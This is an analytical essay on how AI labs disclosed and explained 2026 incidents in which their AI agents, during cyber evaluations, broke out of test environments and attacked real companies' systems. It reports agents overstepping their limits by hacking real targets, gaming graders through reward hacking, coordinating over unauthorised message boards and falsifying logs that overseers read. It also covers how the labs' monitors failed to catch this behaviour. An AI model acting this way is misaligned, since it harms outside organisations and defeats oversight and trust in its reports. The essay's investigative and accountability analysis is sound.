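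The outside review doesn't establish what OpenAI could have noticed and when. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. All the earlier warnings came before that period and the alert of 19 July came after it, so readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. This should make Anthropic's account of its own discovery easier to check.

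OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour. The monitors in use at the time of the break-in did not cover these tests, and other labs can learn from this by checking which of their own tests go unmonitored.

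OpenAI was more straightforward about its break-in during Irregular's tests, which it said it had heard about from Irregular. Meta and Google don't appear to have claimed that they found their own cases. Both confirmed them after press reports, by The Information on Meta, according to Osmonbekov, and by The Wall Street Journal on Google. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was surprised at how long OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken to detect the behaviour. None of the labs had much basis for ranking itself above the others on speed of detection.

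### What a company gains by confessing first

Labs have a good reason to stress that they found a problem themselves, because people tend to trust those who confess. Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for announcing your own bad news before anyone else can. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier research as showing that people judge wrongdoers who come forward more favourably than those exposed by a third party. The studies they cite include one from 2005 by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen.

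Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether it also helps to explain how one discovered the problem. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself. In one version of his confession, he added that he and his team had found the donation through an "extensive investigation". In another, he explained why he had decided to confess. Every version mentioned that he had returned the money, so that readers of the longer confessions wouldn't assume he had done more to put things right.

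The students then rated his trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 9:

| How the students learned of the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| The committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| The politician confessed | 4.75 |
| He confessed and explained why | 5.63 |
| He confessed and described how he found it | 5.73 |

Describing the discovery added about as much trust as the confession itself, although it told the students almost nothing more about the wrongdoing. The researchers then combined this experiment with five similar ones, for a total of 1,573 participants, some of whom read about a negligent doctor instead. Both kinds of explanation still increased trust, but only slightly (a reported correlation of 0.13 for each). The explanations hardly affected credibility and did not make the person seem more expert. Giving both worked no better than giving one.

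Anthropic's "proactive review" and OpenAI's "discovered this anomalous activity internally" are the same kind of claim as the politician's "extensive investigation". The experiments suggest that such a phrase can improve a company's reputation even if other labs can learn little from it. But the participants were students judging an individual, and customers or regulators may judge a company differently. The participants also had no second account to compare with the first. OpenAI's claim looked better in July than it did once readers could compare it with the technical report. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that details of how someone found a problem can also count against them, for example if they found it by chance because they had no regular safety checks.

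A company's existing reputation also matters. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that bad news did considerably less damage to some companies when they disclosed it themselves than when a third party did, but that the source made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. If this applies to AI labs, Anthropic, which is known for its emphasis on safety, may gain less from such claims than a less trusted competitor would.

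### Are these disclosures a form of marketing?

Some critics thought the labs were using their failures to promote themselves. Constellation Research found it "tough not to be cynical" about Anthropic's post and saw a hint to buy the latest version in the passage about the model that stopped. Its analyst Chirag Mehta mocked the post as a boast that Anthropic was much better than OpenAI because "We got 3". When Google confirmed that its model had broken into three companies, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if break-ins were scores on a capability test.

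The charge fits the two companies differently. OpenAI emphasised how powerful its models were, which may appeal to customers who want a strong model. Anthropic did nearly the opposite, writing that Claude had used basic techniques in the attacks, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had not found any complex vulnerabilities. Its selling point was good behaviour, including the newest model's decision to stop.

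The main reply to the charge is that the incidents were bad for business. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI paused some of its training at what it called "significant cost". Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the events had eroded trust in the leading models and would cause the labs problems with customers. He said security was becoming more important to companies choosing a technology supplier.

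These consequences are better evidence against the charge in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI might have faced the subpoena whatever it wrote. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer. It also published corrections in September that made its July post look worse, which would be odd if its only aim was promotion. But the July post still described the break-ins in the most flattering way, even though disclosing them harmed Anthropic.

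Flattering comparisons may not work. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that stealing thunder improved people's reactions only if they were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Constellation Research's reaction to Anthropic's list is consistent with this. A lab that wants to be trusted for disclosing a failure may therefore do better to describe it fully and leave comparisons with rivals to others.

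## Whom do labs blame, and did the blame survive investigation?

Most accounts of a failure name a cause, which helps other labs look for the same weakness. If a supplier misconfigured a test, other labs should check their own suppliers, but that won't help if training taught the model to cheat. The table lists the main proposed causes and the labs that named them in their first accounts of the 2026 break-ins.

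| Cause | Who named it first in 2026 | What another lab would check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Meta (Irregular's misconfiguration); OpenAI (a flaw in another company's software) | How it vets suppliers' work |
| Test setup | Anthropic (open internet access); OpenAI, in Irregular's tests (a clash of names) | Network access and the names of fictional targets |
| Prompt | Anthropic (no limits on where to look) | The wording of its instructions |
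| Model | OpenAI (models "hyperfocused" on the test) | What its models do when they get stuck |
| Training | Nobody | Which behaviour its training rewards |
| Management | Nobody, though Anthropic listed checks that it and Irregular had missed | Who reads alerts and who can stop a test |
| User | Nobody, since no customer was involved | Its monitoring for misuse |

Training and management are the causes a lab controls most. They also take the longest to investigate, so leaving them out of the first accounts doesn't prove bad faith.

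A lab can spread the blame and accept responsibility for the fixes in the same post. In July, Anthropic attributed the open internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With "as if", Anthropic took on the whole repair without accepting the whole blame. It linked this approach to the blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the conditions that allowed an error rather than a person to punish. But it didn't explain what the two companies had misunderstood, or which of them should have closed the connection. A lab that works with a similar supplier therefore can't tell which of its own arrangements to check.

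By the end of August, the promise had led Anthropic to ask every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include checking before each test that the environment is sealed, and confirming that the task has a solution.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably", because the prompt said they had no internet access. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, which kept describing the internet as part of the exercise.

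Some facts in the same post didn't fit this well. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that uploading its package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

On 31 August, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also suspected that training was partly the cause. AI labs train models on many practice tasks, called environments, and reward success. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, or easy to cheat on, training can reward cheating. Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10% of the environments for various problems.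 But its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents. Anthropic blamed the incidents on flaws that remained after its clean-up in the spring, and called that clean-up "a major reason" why its released models were unlikely to behave worse. The experiment supports the second claim only indirectly.

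Anthropic withdrew the July explanation on 9 September. It now believed the models had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on ("biased reasoning") and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm ("recklessness"). It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

The main new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers cut off the transcript of an incident at a chosen point, change the evidence the model sees, and let it continue many times. An AI grader then checks how often the harmful action still occurs. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely thought the internet was simulated, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it attack less often.

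Adding signs that the target was real made almost no difference to how often Mythos 5 went on acting outside the test, which it did in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. The signs did increase how often it said, when it was about to commit to uploading its package, that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. In a related check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of evidence from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its actions.

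Opus 4.7 failed differently, in that it identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. In re-runs of the unaltered transcript, it went on to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed this rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions were limited to reading data. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the interactions completely.

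These results also cast some doubt on the idea that a better prompt would have solved the problem. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the limits. That may be right for Opus 4.7. But Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% when it had taken three more steps after reading it. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the beginning might have lost its effect long before the model did any damage.

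The experiments cast the most doubt on the most reassuring part of the July post, the newest model's decision to stop. When Anthropic re-ran this model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in just 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the original decision "may have been a lucky outcome". The model might still have stopped later. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. But if a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never have stopped, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The evidence that the company was real did have some effect, since the model never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one.

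Resampling is imperfect because the model continues from a transcript that already contains its own misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and because the researchers' edits can't perfectly imitate the original environment. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. It also built simulated versions of the tests and ran models through them from the start. In a version of the hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% is a poor guide to how they would treat a real company. The drop from 80% is more informative because all three models took the same test.

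Anthropic's July explanation was more incomplete than false. The break-ins needed both a faulty setup and a model willing to exploit it, and Anthropic named the faulty setup but largely excused the model. It still holds that none of the break-ins would have happened in properly sealed environments, and this seems right. More operational causes have also emerged since July. The newest model went looking for other targets after the environment had shut down the machine it was supposed to attack. When researchers re-ran it from that point and gave it a way to end an unworkable task without penalty, it always did so within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but it was kept from quitting by a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own harness, which can't be blamed on the supplier.

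Anthropic attributed its early mistake to a first analysis that was "constrained due to our desire to disclose incidents in a timely manner". This explanation is plausible but partial. The company published six days after identifying the incidents, and experiments of this kind take much longer, so a lack of time explains why it had little evidence about the cause. That doesn't explain why Anthropic announced a conclusion instead of calling the cause unknown, especially one that favoured its models, when Opus 4.7's behaviour already counted against that conclusion.

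The cause in training is still unclear. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. Training records contained examples of it, but these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the environments weren't directly rewarding it. This weakens the August suspicion for the biased reasoning, one of the two faults. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

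No outsider has yet publicly confirmed the September account. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with a possible extension, but as of early December it does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. Two other METR publications on Anthropic do not check the causes of the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a document Anthropic had written. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about the speed of AI research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did release the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can at least test its reading of the worst case.

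### How OpenAI's explanation changed

On 21 July, OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections. It described the test environment as "highly isolated". A reader would think that the environment was sound and the attack on it extraordinary.

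Fortune reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail about how the attack had happened, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack the day before, saying the investigation was continuing. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

The timeline in the report, published on 26 August, undercut OpenAI's description of the environment as "highly isolated". The flawed software was Artifactory, a JFrog service that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. According to OpenAI, agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May. Staff found it compromised again on 5 July, after which OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog and resumed testing. The agents then found a different flaw, so "previously unknown" was accurate. But when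 OpenAI called the environment highly isolated, it had known for more than two weeks that Artifactory had failed before. OpenAI had also chosen to give many research workloads the same Artifactory credentials, which the agents used to set up their first message board.

In its August account, OpenAI shifted much of the explanation to causes inside the company. It listed four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. It traced some of them to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that fed into the main attacking model. It found that probing for such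 weaknesses and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as the run went on.

OpenAI also blamed its weak response to early warnings and gaps in its safeguards, such as the lack of monitoring in these tests. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its customer products. This finding is useful to other labs, which often test models without their products' instructions and harness. It also reassures customers, because it implies that the product they pay for is far safer than the version that attacked Hugging Face.

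These admissions are hard to dismiss as self-serving, because a company that wanted only to protect itself could have blamed only the flaw in JFrog's software. However, the technical report does protect OpenAI when it describes the attack as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI's own timeline shows similar behaviour in May, June and July, and each of the three factors was present because of how OpenAI trained its models or ran its tests. Other labs would be unwise to treat the combination as rare.

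### What METR and Redwood confirmed and disputed

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report, which the investigators had not seen. They confirmed that impossible tasks were an important cause. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible in this sense, but the 198 tasks that OpenAI reported no model had solved make up only 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scoring checked only for the right answer, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by reaching the answer another way.

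The investigators also ruled out unclear instructions as an excuse. Each agent had to use one specified weakness and was warned in the prompt that it would fail if it used another approach. Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the prompts had set no limits.

METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and in August it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so they could have handed in the answers and received full marks. OpenAI's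 August post describes the same mistaken belief, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis. The emphasis still matters for prevention, because a lab that believed OpenAI's July account might hide its test solutions more carefully, which would have done little to stop these agents. The Decoder repeated that account, writing that the goal was to steal test solutions, and a correction a month later probably reached fewer people.

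OpenAI quoted agents that had refused to take part as evidence that some ethical limits had held. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had shown a general tendency to set up improvised message boards since at least May, which is another reason to doubt that the events were a rare coincidence.

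OpenAI's and METR's accounts also conflict over the records themselves. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The two may be referring to different logs, but nobody has publicly reconciled the statements. The tampering that METR found consisted of small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary of the investigation that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI reached a similar view. Still, every conclusion about what caused the attack depends on these transcripts.

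The investigation had other weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out itself. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. The model often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, which METR thought might have made its summaries too charitable. The investigators could not question the main attacking model. OpenAI could redact non-public information and gave feedback on emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged making some judgement calls while aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

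The limits on what the investigators were asked to examine are probably more important. OpenAI asked them to add a question about whether ExploitGym, a benchmark that others had built, contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators therefore provided independent support for the cause that lay partly with outsiders, but did not test the causes inside OpenAI. Since the untested claims are mostly admissions of fault, they are more likely to be incomplete than false.

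### Two explanations from 2025

Two earlier cases show how differently labs can explain a fault in a product already in use. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on 14 May, against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

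xAI blamed an individual when it called the change "unauthorized", but it also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. The bypass is the more useful cause for other labs, because any of them might employ someone who tries the same thing. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got through. It had given a similar explanation in February 2025, after users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, which faulted a competitor as well as an individual. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a change to code that it described as independent of the underlying language model. No outside investigator appears to have tested any of these explanations,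 but the repeated incidents suggest that xAI's controls over changes were also a cause.

In April 2025, OpenAI blamed its own training for a faulty ChatGPT update. The update, released on 25 April, made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May, described the training and the decision to release the update. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

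OpenAI also faulted its own tests. The model had done well in standard evaluations and a small user trial, but none of the release tests measured excessive agreeableness. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. Other labs could immediately add a test for excessive agreeableness and give testers' misgivings more weight.

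In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI identified causes in its training and management within a week, so speed looks like a weaker excuse for Anthropic's mistake in July 2026. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI knew exactly which update had changed the model's behaviour and could compare the model before and after it. ChatGPT also hadn't broken into another company's systems, so a frank account was less likely to help someone sue.

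### How companies usually explain bad results

Psychologists call it self-serving attribution when people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. Companies do it too. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) examined the letters to shareholders in 181 annual reports from 1972 and 1974, a good and a bad year for the American economy. Companies attributed bad results more often than good ones to causes that were external, temporary and beyond their control. Meta's reference to a supplier's misconfiguration and the emphasis on setup in Anthropic's first account both fit this pattern closely.

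Such explanations need not be dishonest. Managers plan for success, so good results look like the product of their plans, and bad ones usually follow from something they did not foresee. Bettman and Weitz's results did not settle whether companies were protecting their image or reasoning in good faith from what they knew. The same doubt applies to the labs. In late July, for example, the open internet connection was the only cause Anthropic could establish quickly.

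*Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (Salancik and Meindl, 1984) examines how 18 American corporations explained their results in annual reports over 18 years. Managers of companies whose results swung widely had less real control than managers of stable companies, yet they were more inclined to claim responsibility for bad results as well as good ones. When they did blame the environment, they tended to also announce a change of executives or some other sign of action. Salancik and Meindl interpreted this as an attempt to appear in control.

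Investors may reward companies that accept the blame for bad results. *Mea Culpa* (Lee, Peterson and Tiedens, 2004) found that participants in an experiment thought better of a fictional company when it attributed its bad results to causes within its control. It also examined the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years and found that companies that explained bad results this way had higher share prices a year later. The second finding is only a correlation from a small group of companies, and managers may be readier to admit mistakes when they already expect a recovery. The explanations in annual reports are also mostly about disappointing earnings. An admission about a break-in could be used in court, so its financial effect might be quite different.

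The last two studies give reason not to treat self-blame as proof of honesty. A company that faults its own decisions also implies that it can put things right, which is what customers and investors want to hear. Anthropic's promise to act as if it alone were responsible, made in the same post that described a misunderstanding with a supplier, resembles what Salancik and Meindl saw in the unstable companies. OpenAI's August list of causes likewise came with a detailed plan for fixing each one. Both companies may have been sincere, but an engineer at another lab has better reason to rely on Anthropic's resampling results than on its acceptance of responsibility, because outsiders with access could test again how the model behaves when the evidence changes.

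## When does competition lead a lab to disclose, and when to stay silent?

Google knew by late July 2026 about Gemini's three break-ins in May. It made sure the three companies knew, but it published nothing until The Wall Street Journal approached it in September, after the other three labs had confirmed similar cases. *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026) calls the silence "curious" because Google had reportedly thought the incident important enough to notify the federal government.

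### Google's reasons

Google's main argument was that Gemini had behaved well. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told The Verge, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) reports that she told the Journal "the model acted appropriately". Google called the episode a case of "mistaken identity". It saw no need to tell the public because it saw no misalignment, an explanation that Bot Mutiny traces to the Journal and McKay traces to The New York Times. Google also said the break-ins had done no damage, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

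These reasons have some weight. The victims already knew, and Anthropic had publicly described the open internet connection, so other labs could check for the same fault without Google's help.

But they could not learn how Gemini had behaved once it was online. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising a real target. If Gemini did stop every time, other labs would want to know what Google had done differently in training. Adkins said the events "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", which was a good reason to disclose them in July. Google could also have helped to explain why the tests were open to the internet. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and another customer's account might have shown what the misunderstanding was.

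The claim that Gemini acted appropriately is also weaker than it sounds. In one case the model stopped only after it had guessed passwords until it got in, and nobody at Google seems to have noticed for about two months. McKay adds that outsiders can hardly verify a model's account of its own reasons. Anthropic made a similar claim in July about its newest model, but its re-runs suggested that the model had stopped by luck. Anthropic published that result nine days before Google praised Gemini for stopping. Google does not appear to have published any re-runs, and it named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini.

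Press accounts differ even on what ended the intrusions. Adkins said the model stopped when it realised that the companies were real. The Hacker News reported that the agents halted after "safety mechanisms were triggered". Engineers at another lab could copy a safety mechanism, but if the model stopped on its own, they would have to ask how reliably a model does that.

Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, told the Journal that Google seemed to be trying to "hide behind the norms" of vulnerability disclosure, according to McKay. Under those norms, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. Cable called the break-ins "a very different problem", which seems right. Even if the norms applied, they would not have justified a long silence. Irregular said on 18 September that it had fixed all known problems on its side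 weeks earlier, so the usual reason for waiting no longer applied.

OpenAI also kept quiet. In September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, as Willison recounts. A report the three had helped write a week earlier described OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, with some posing as its administrator. Glyn Moody wrote on the technology blog Techdirt that OpenAI seemed to have known about the wiki for months. By then, OpenAI had published far more about the Hugging Face attack than Google ever did about Gemini, so a detailed report on one incident is poor evidence that a lab has disclosed the others.

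### Why silence ought to look bad

Two papers in economic theory, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), show that under some conditions a company can't gain by hiding bad news.

Suppose every lab has searched its records for safety failures. If customers, investors and governments saw the results, they would value each lab at between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely. A lab can publish its results or stay silent, but it can't lie.

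Suppose labs' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all the labs stayed silent, outsiders would value each of them at the average, 50. Every lab with a result above 50 would then gain by publishing. Outsiders would realise that the labs still silent were all below 50 and value them at 25, so the labs between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. The value of silence would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a lab with the worst possible result had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it described AI labs well, they would disclose their results without being forced to.

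But the argument holds only if outsiders know that the lab has results and publishing is free. Robert Verrecchia dropped the second condition in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), where publishing has a cost, for example because it reveals something useful to rivals. If that cost is 10 points, unravelling stops at 20. The silent labs are worth 10 on average, and a lab with a result of 20 would also be worth only 10 after the cost, so it gains nothing by publishing. AI labs face this kind of cost, since a full account of a failure can reveal how a lab trains and tests its models.

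In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that outsiders know whether a company has anything to report. If they don't know, a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

### A worked example

Let q be the probability, as outsiders see it, that a lab has done a candid review. A lab that has not done one has nothing to publish and is worth 50 on average. A lab that has done one publishes any result above some threshold t and hides any result below it. Two groups of labs are therefore silent:

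- labs without a review, which make up a share 1 − q of all labs and are worth 50 on average
- labs hiding a poor result, which make up a share q × t/100 of all labs and are worth t/2 on average

Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent lab at the average of both. A lab whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average has to equal t:

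t = [50(1 − q) + (qt/100)(t/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt/100]

Multiplying both sides by the second bracket gives:

t(1 − q) + qt²/100 = 50(1 − q) + qt²/200

Moving everything to one side and multiplying by 200 gives a quadratic equation:

qt² + 200(1 − q)t − 10,000(1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution simplifies to:

t = 100√(1 − q) ÷ [1 + √(1 − q)]

When q is 0.5, √(1 − q) is about 0.707, so t is 70.7 ÷ 1.707, or about 41. When q is 0.9, t is about 24. By the same algebra, the share of labs that stay silent is √(1 − q), and the share of those silent labs that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − q).

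| Chance that a lab has done a review (q) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Labs that stay silent | Silent labs that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Silence does a lab little harm when safety reviews are rare, because almost no silent lab has looked for failures. Once reviews are common, outsiders value silent labs less because most of them are hiding failures.

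The share of all labs that hide a result barely changes from the second row to the third, going from 21% to 22%. More labs have done a review and could hide its result, but each of them is less likely to. The hidden results are worse, averaging 12 points instead of 21. As reviews become more common, labs therefore disclose moderately bad results first and the worst results last, if at all.

Adding Verrecchia's cost makes silence more attractive again. With q at 0.9 and a cost of 10 points, the threshold rises from 24 to about 35.

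### How one disclosure puts pressure on the other labs

Before July 2026, outsiders had little reason to think any lab had searched its old test records for break-ins. OpenAI's post of 21 July, which Fortune (2026) called "a stunning announcement", gave every lab a reason to look, and Anthropic's post nine days later showed how to do it. After that, an outsider could reasonably assume that a competent rival had either run a similar search or decided against it, so q in the example had risen for every lab.

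A public call for other labs to carry out similar reviews raises q further, because a rival can no longer plausibly say that it had not thought of doing one. The call also serves the lab that makes it, which has already suffered the bad press and stands to gain if its competitors do too. This is one of the few ways in which rivalry directly helps safety, since the call gives other labs a reason to search whatever the motive behind it.

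One lab's bad news also lowers outsiders' expectations of the other labs. Suppose outsiders now expect results to fall between 0 and 80 instead of 0 and 100. With q at 0.5, the threshold for publishing drops from 41 to 33, so a lab with a result of 35, which would have stayed silent before, now gains by publishing.

For Irregular's customers, q should have been close to 1 by mid-August, because OpenAI and Irregular had both publicly mentioned cases at other labs. Anyone who knew who the customers were could have guessed that a customer that was still silent probably had something to report.

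### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, looked for this kind of hiding among hacked companies. It compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, compared with about 0.7% for a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose once investors already put the likelihood of an attack at about 40%.

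Dye's theory predicts a gap like this. In the example with q at 0.5, suppose outsiders start by valuing every lab at 50. A lab with a result of 45 publishes it and loses 5 points. A lab with a result of 20 stays silent and is valued at 41, so it loses a further 21 points if someone later reveals the result.

Severity may not fully explain the gap. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment or wondering what else the company was hiding. The withheld attacks in the study are only those that outsiders discovered, which were probably bigger than the ones that never came out. If so, the typical hidden attack is milder than the 3.6% figure suggests. The 40% estimate is less certain than the price falls because it depends on the researchers' model of how managers decide.

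For AI labs, the exact percentages are probably less useful than the finding that managers wait until investors are suspicious before they disclose. This implies that outsiders get more disclosure by finding things out themselves than by asking companies to be open.

### Did the labs disclose in the order the theory predicts?

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed first, although its attack on Hugging Face was arguably the worst case, and Google disclosed last, although Gemini had reportedly stopped each time. This is closer to the reverse of the order in the simplest version of the theory, where labs with the best news publish first.

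Who else had the evidence helps explain the order of disclosure. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI acknowledged it, and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI also made its 4 August disclosure under pressure. AISI published its own report the same day, and Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that Reuters had reported the previous Friday that OpenAI was investigating further cases. Meta and Google spoke only after journalists had learned of their cases.

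Anthropic's post of 30 July is the best example of voluntary disclosure, because no victim had complained. One possible reason, based on theory, is that OpenAI's disclosure had made people likely to ask what Anthropic had found in its own records. Anthropic also sells itself on safety, so it may have had more to lose from exposure than a company like Google, most of whose business lies elsewhere. When Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in September, it was already preparing to show METR its transcripts. Hiding the incident from the public would have meant either hiding it from METR too or trusting METR to keep quiet. Inviting an independent reviewer therefore makes it much harder for a lab to stay silent.

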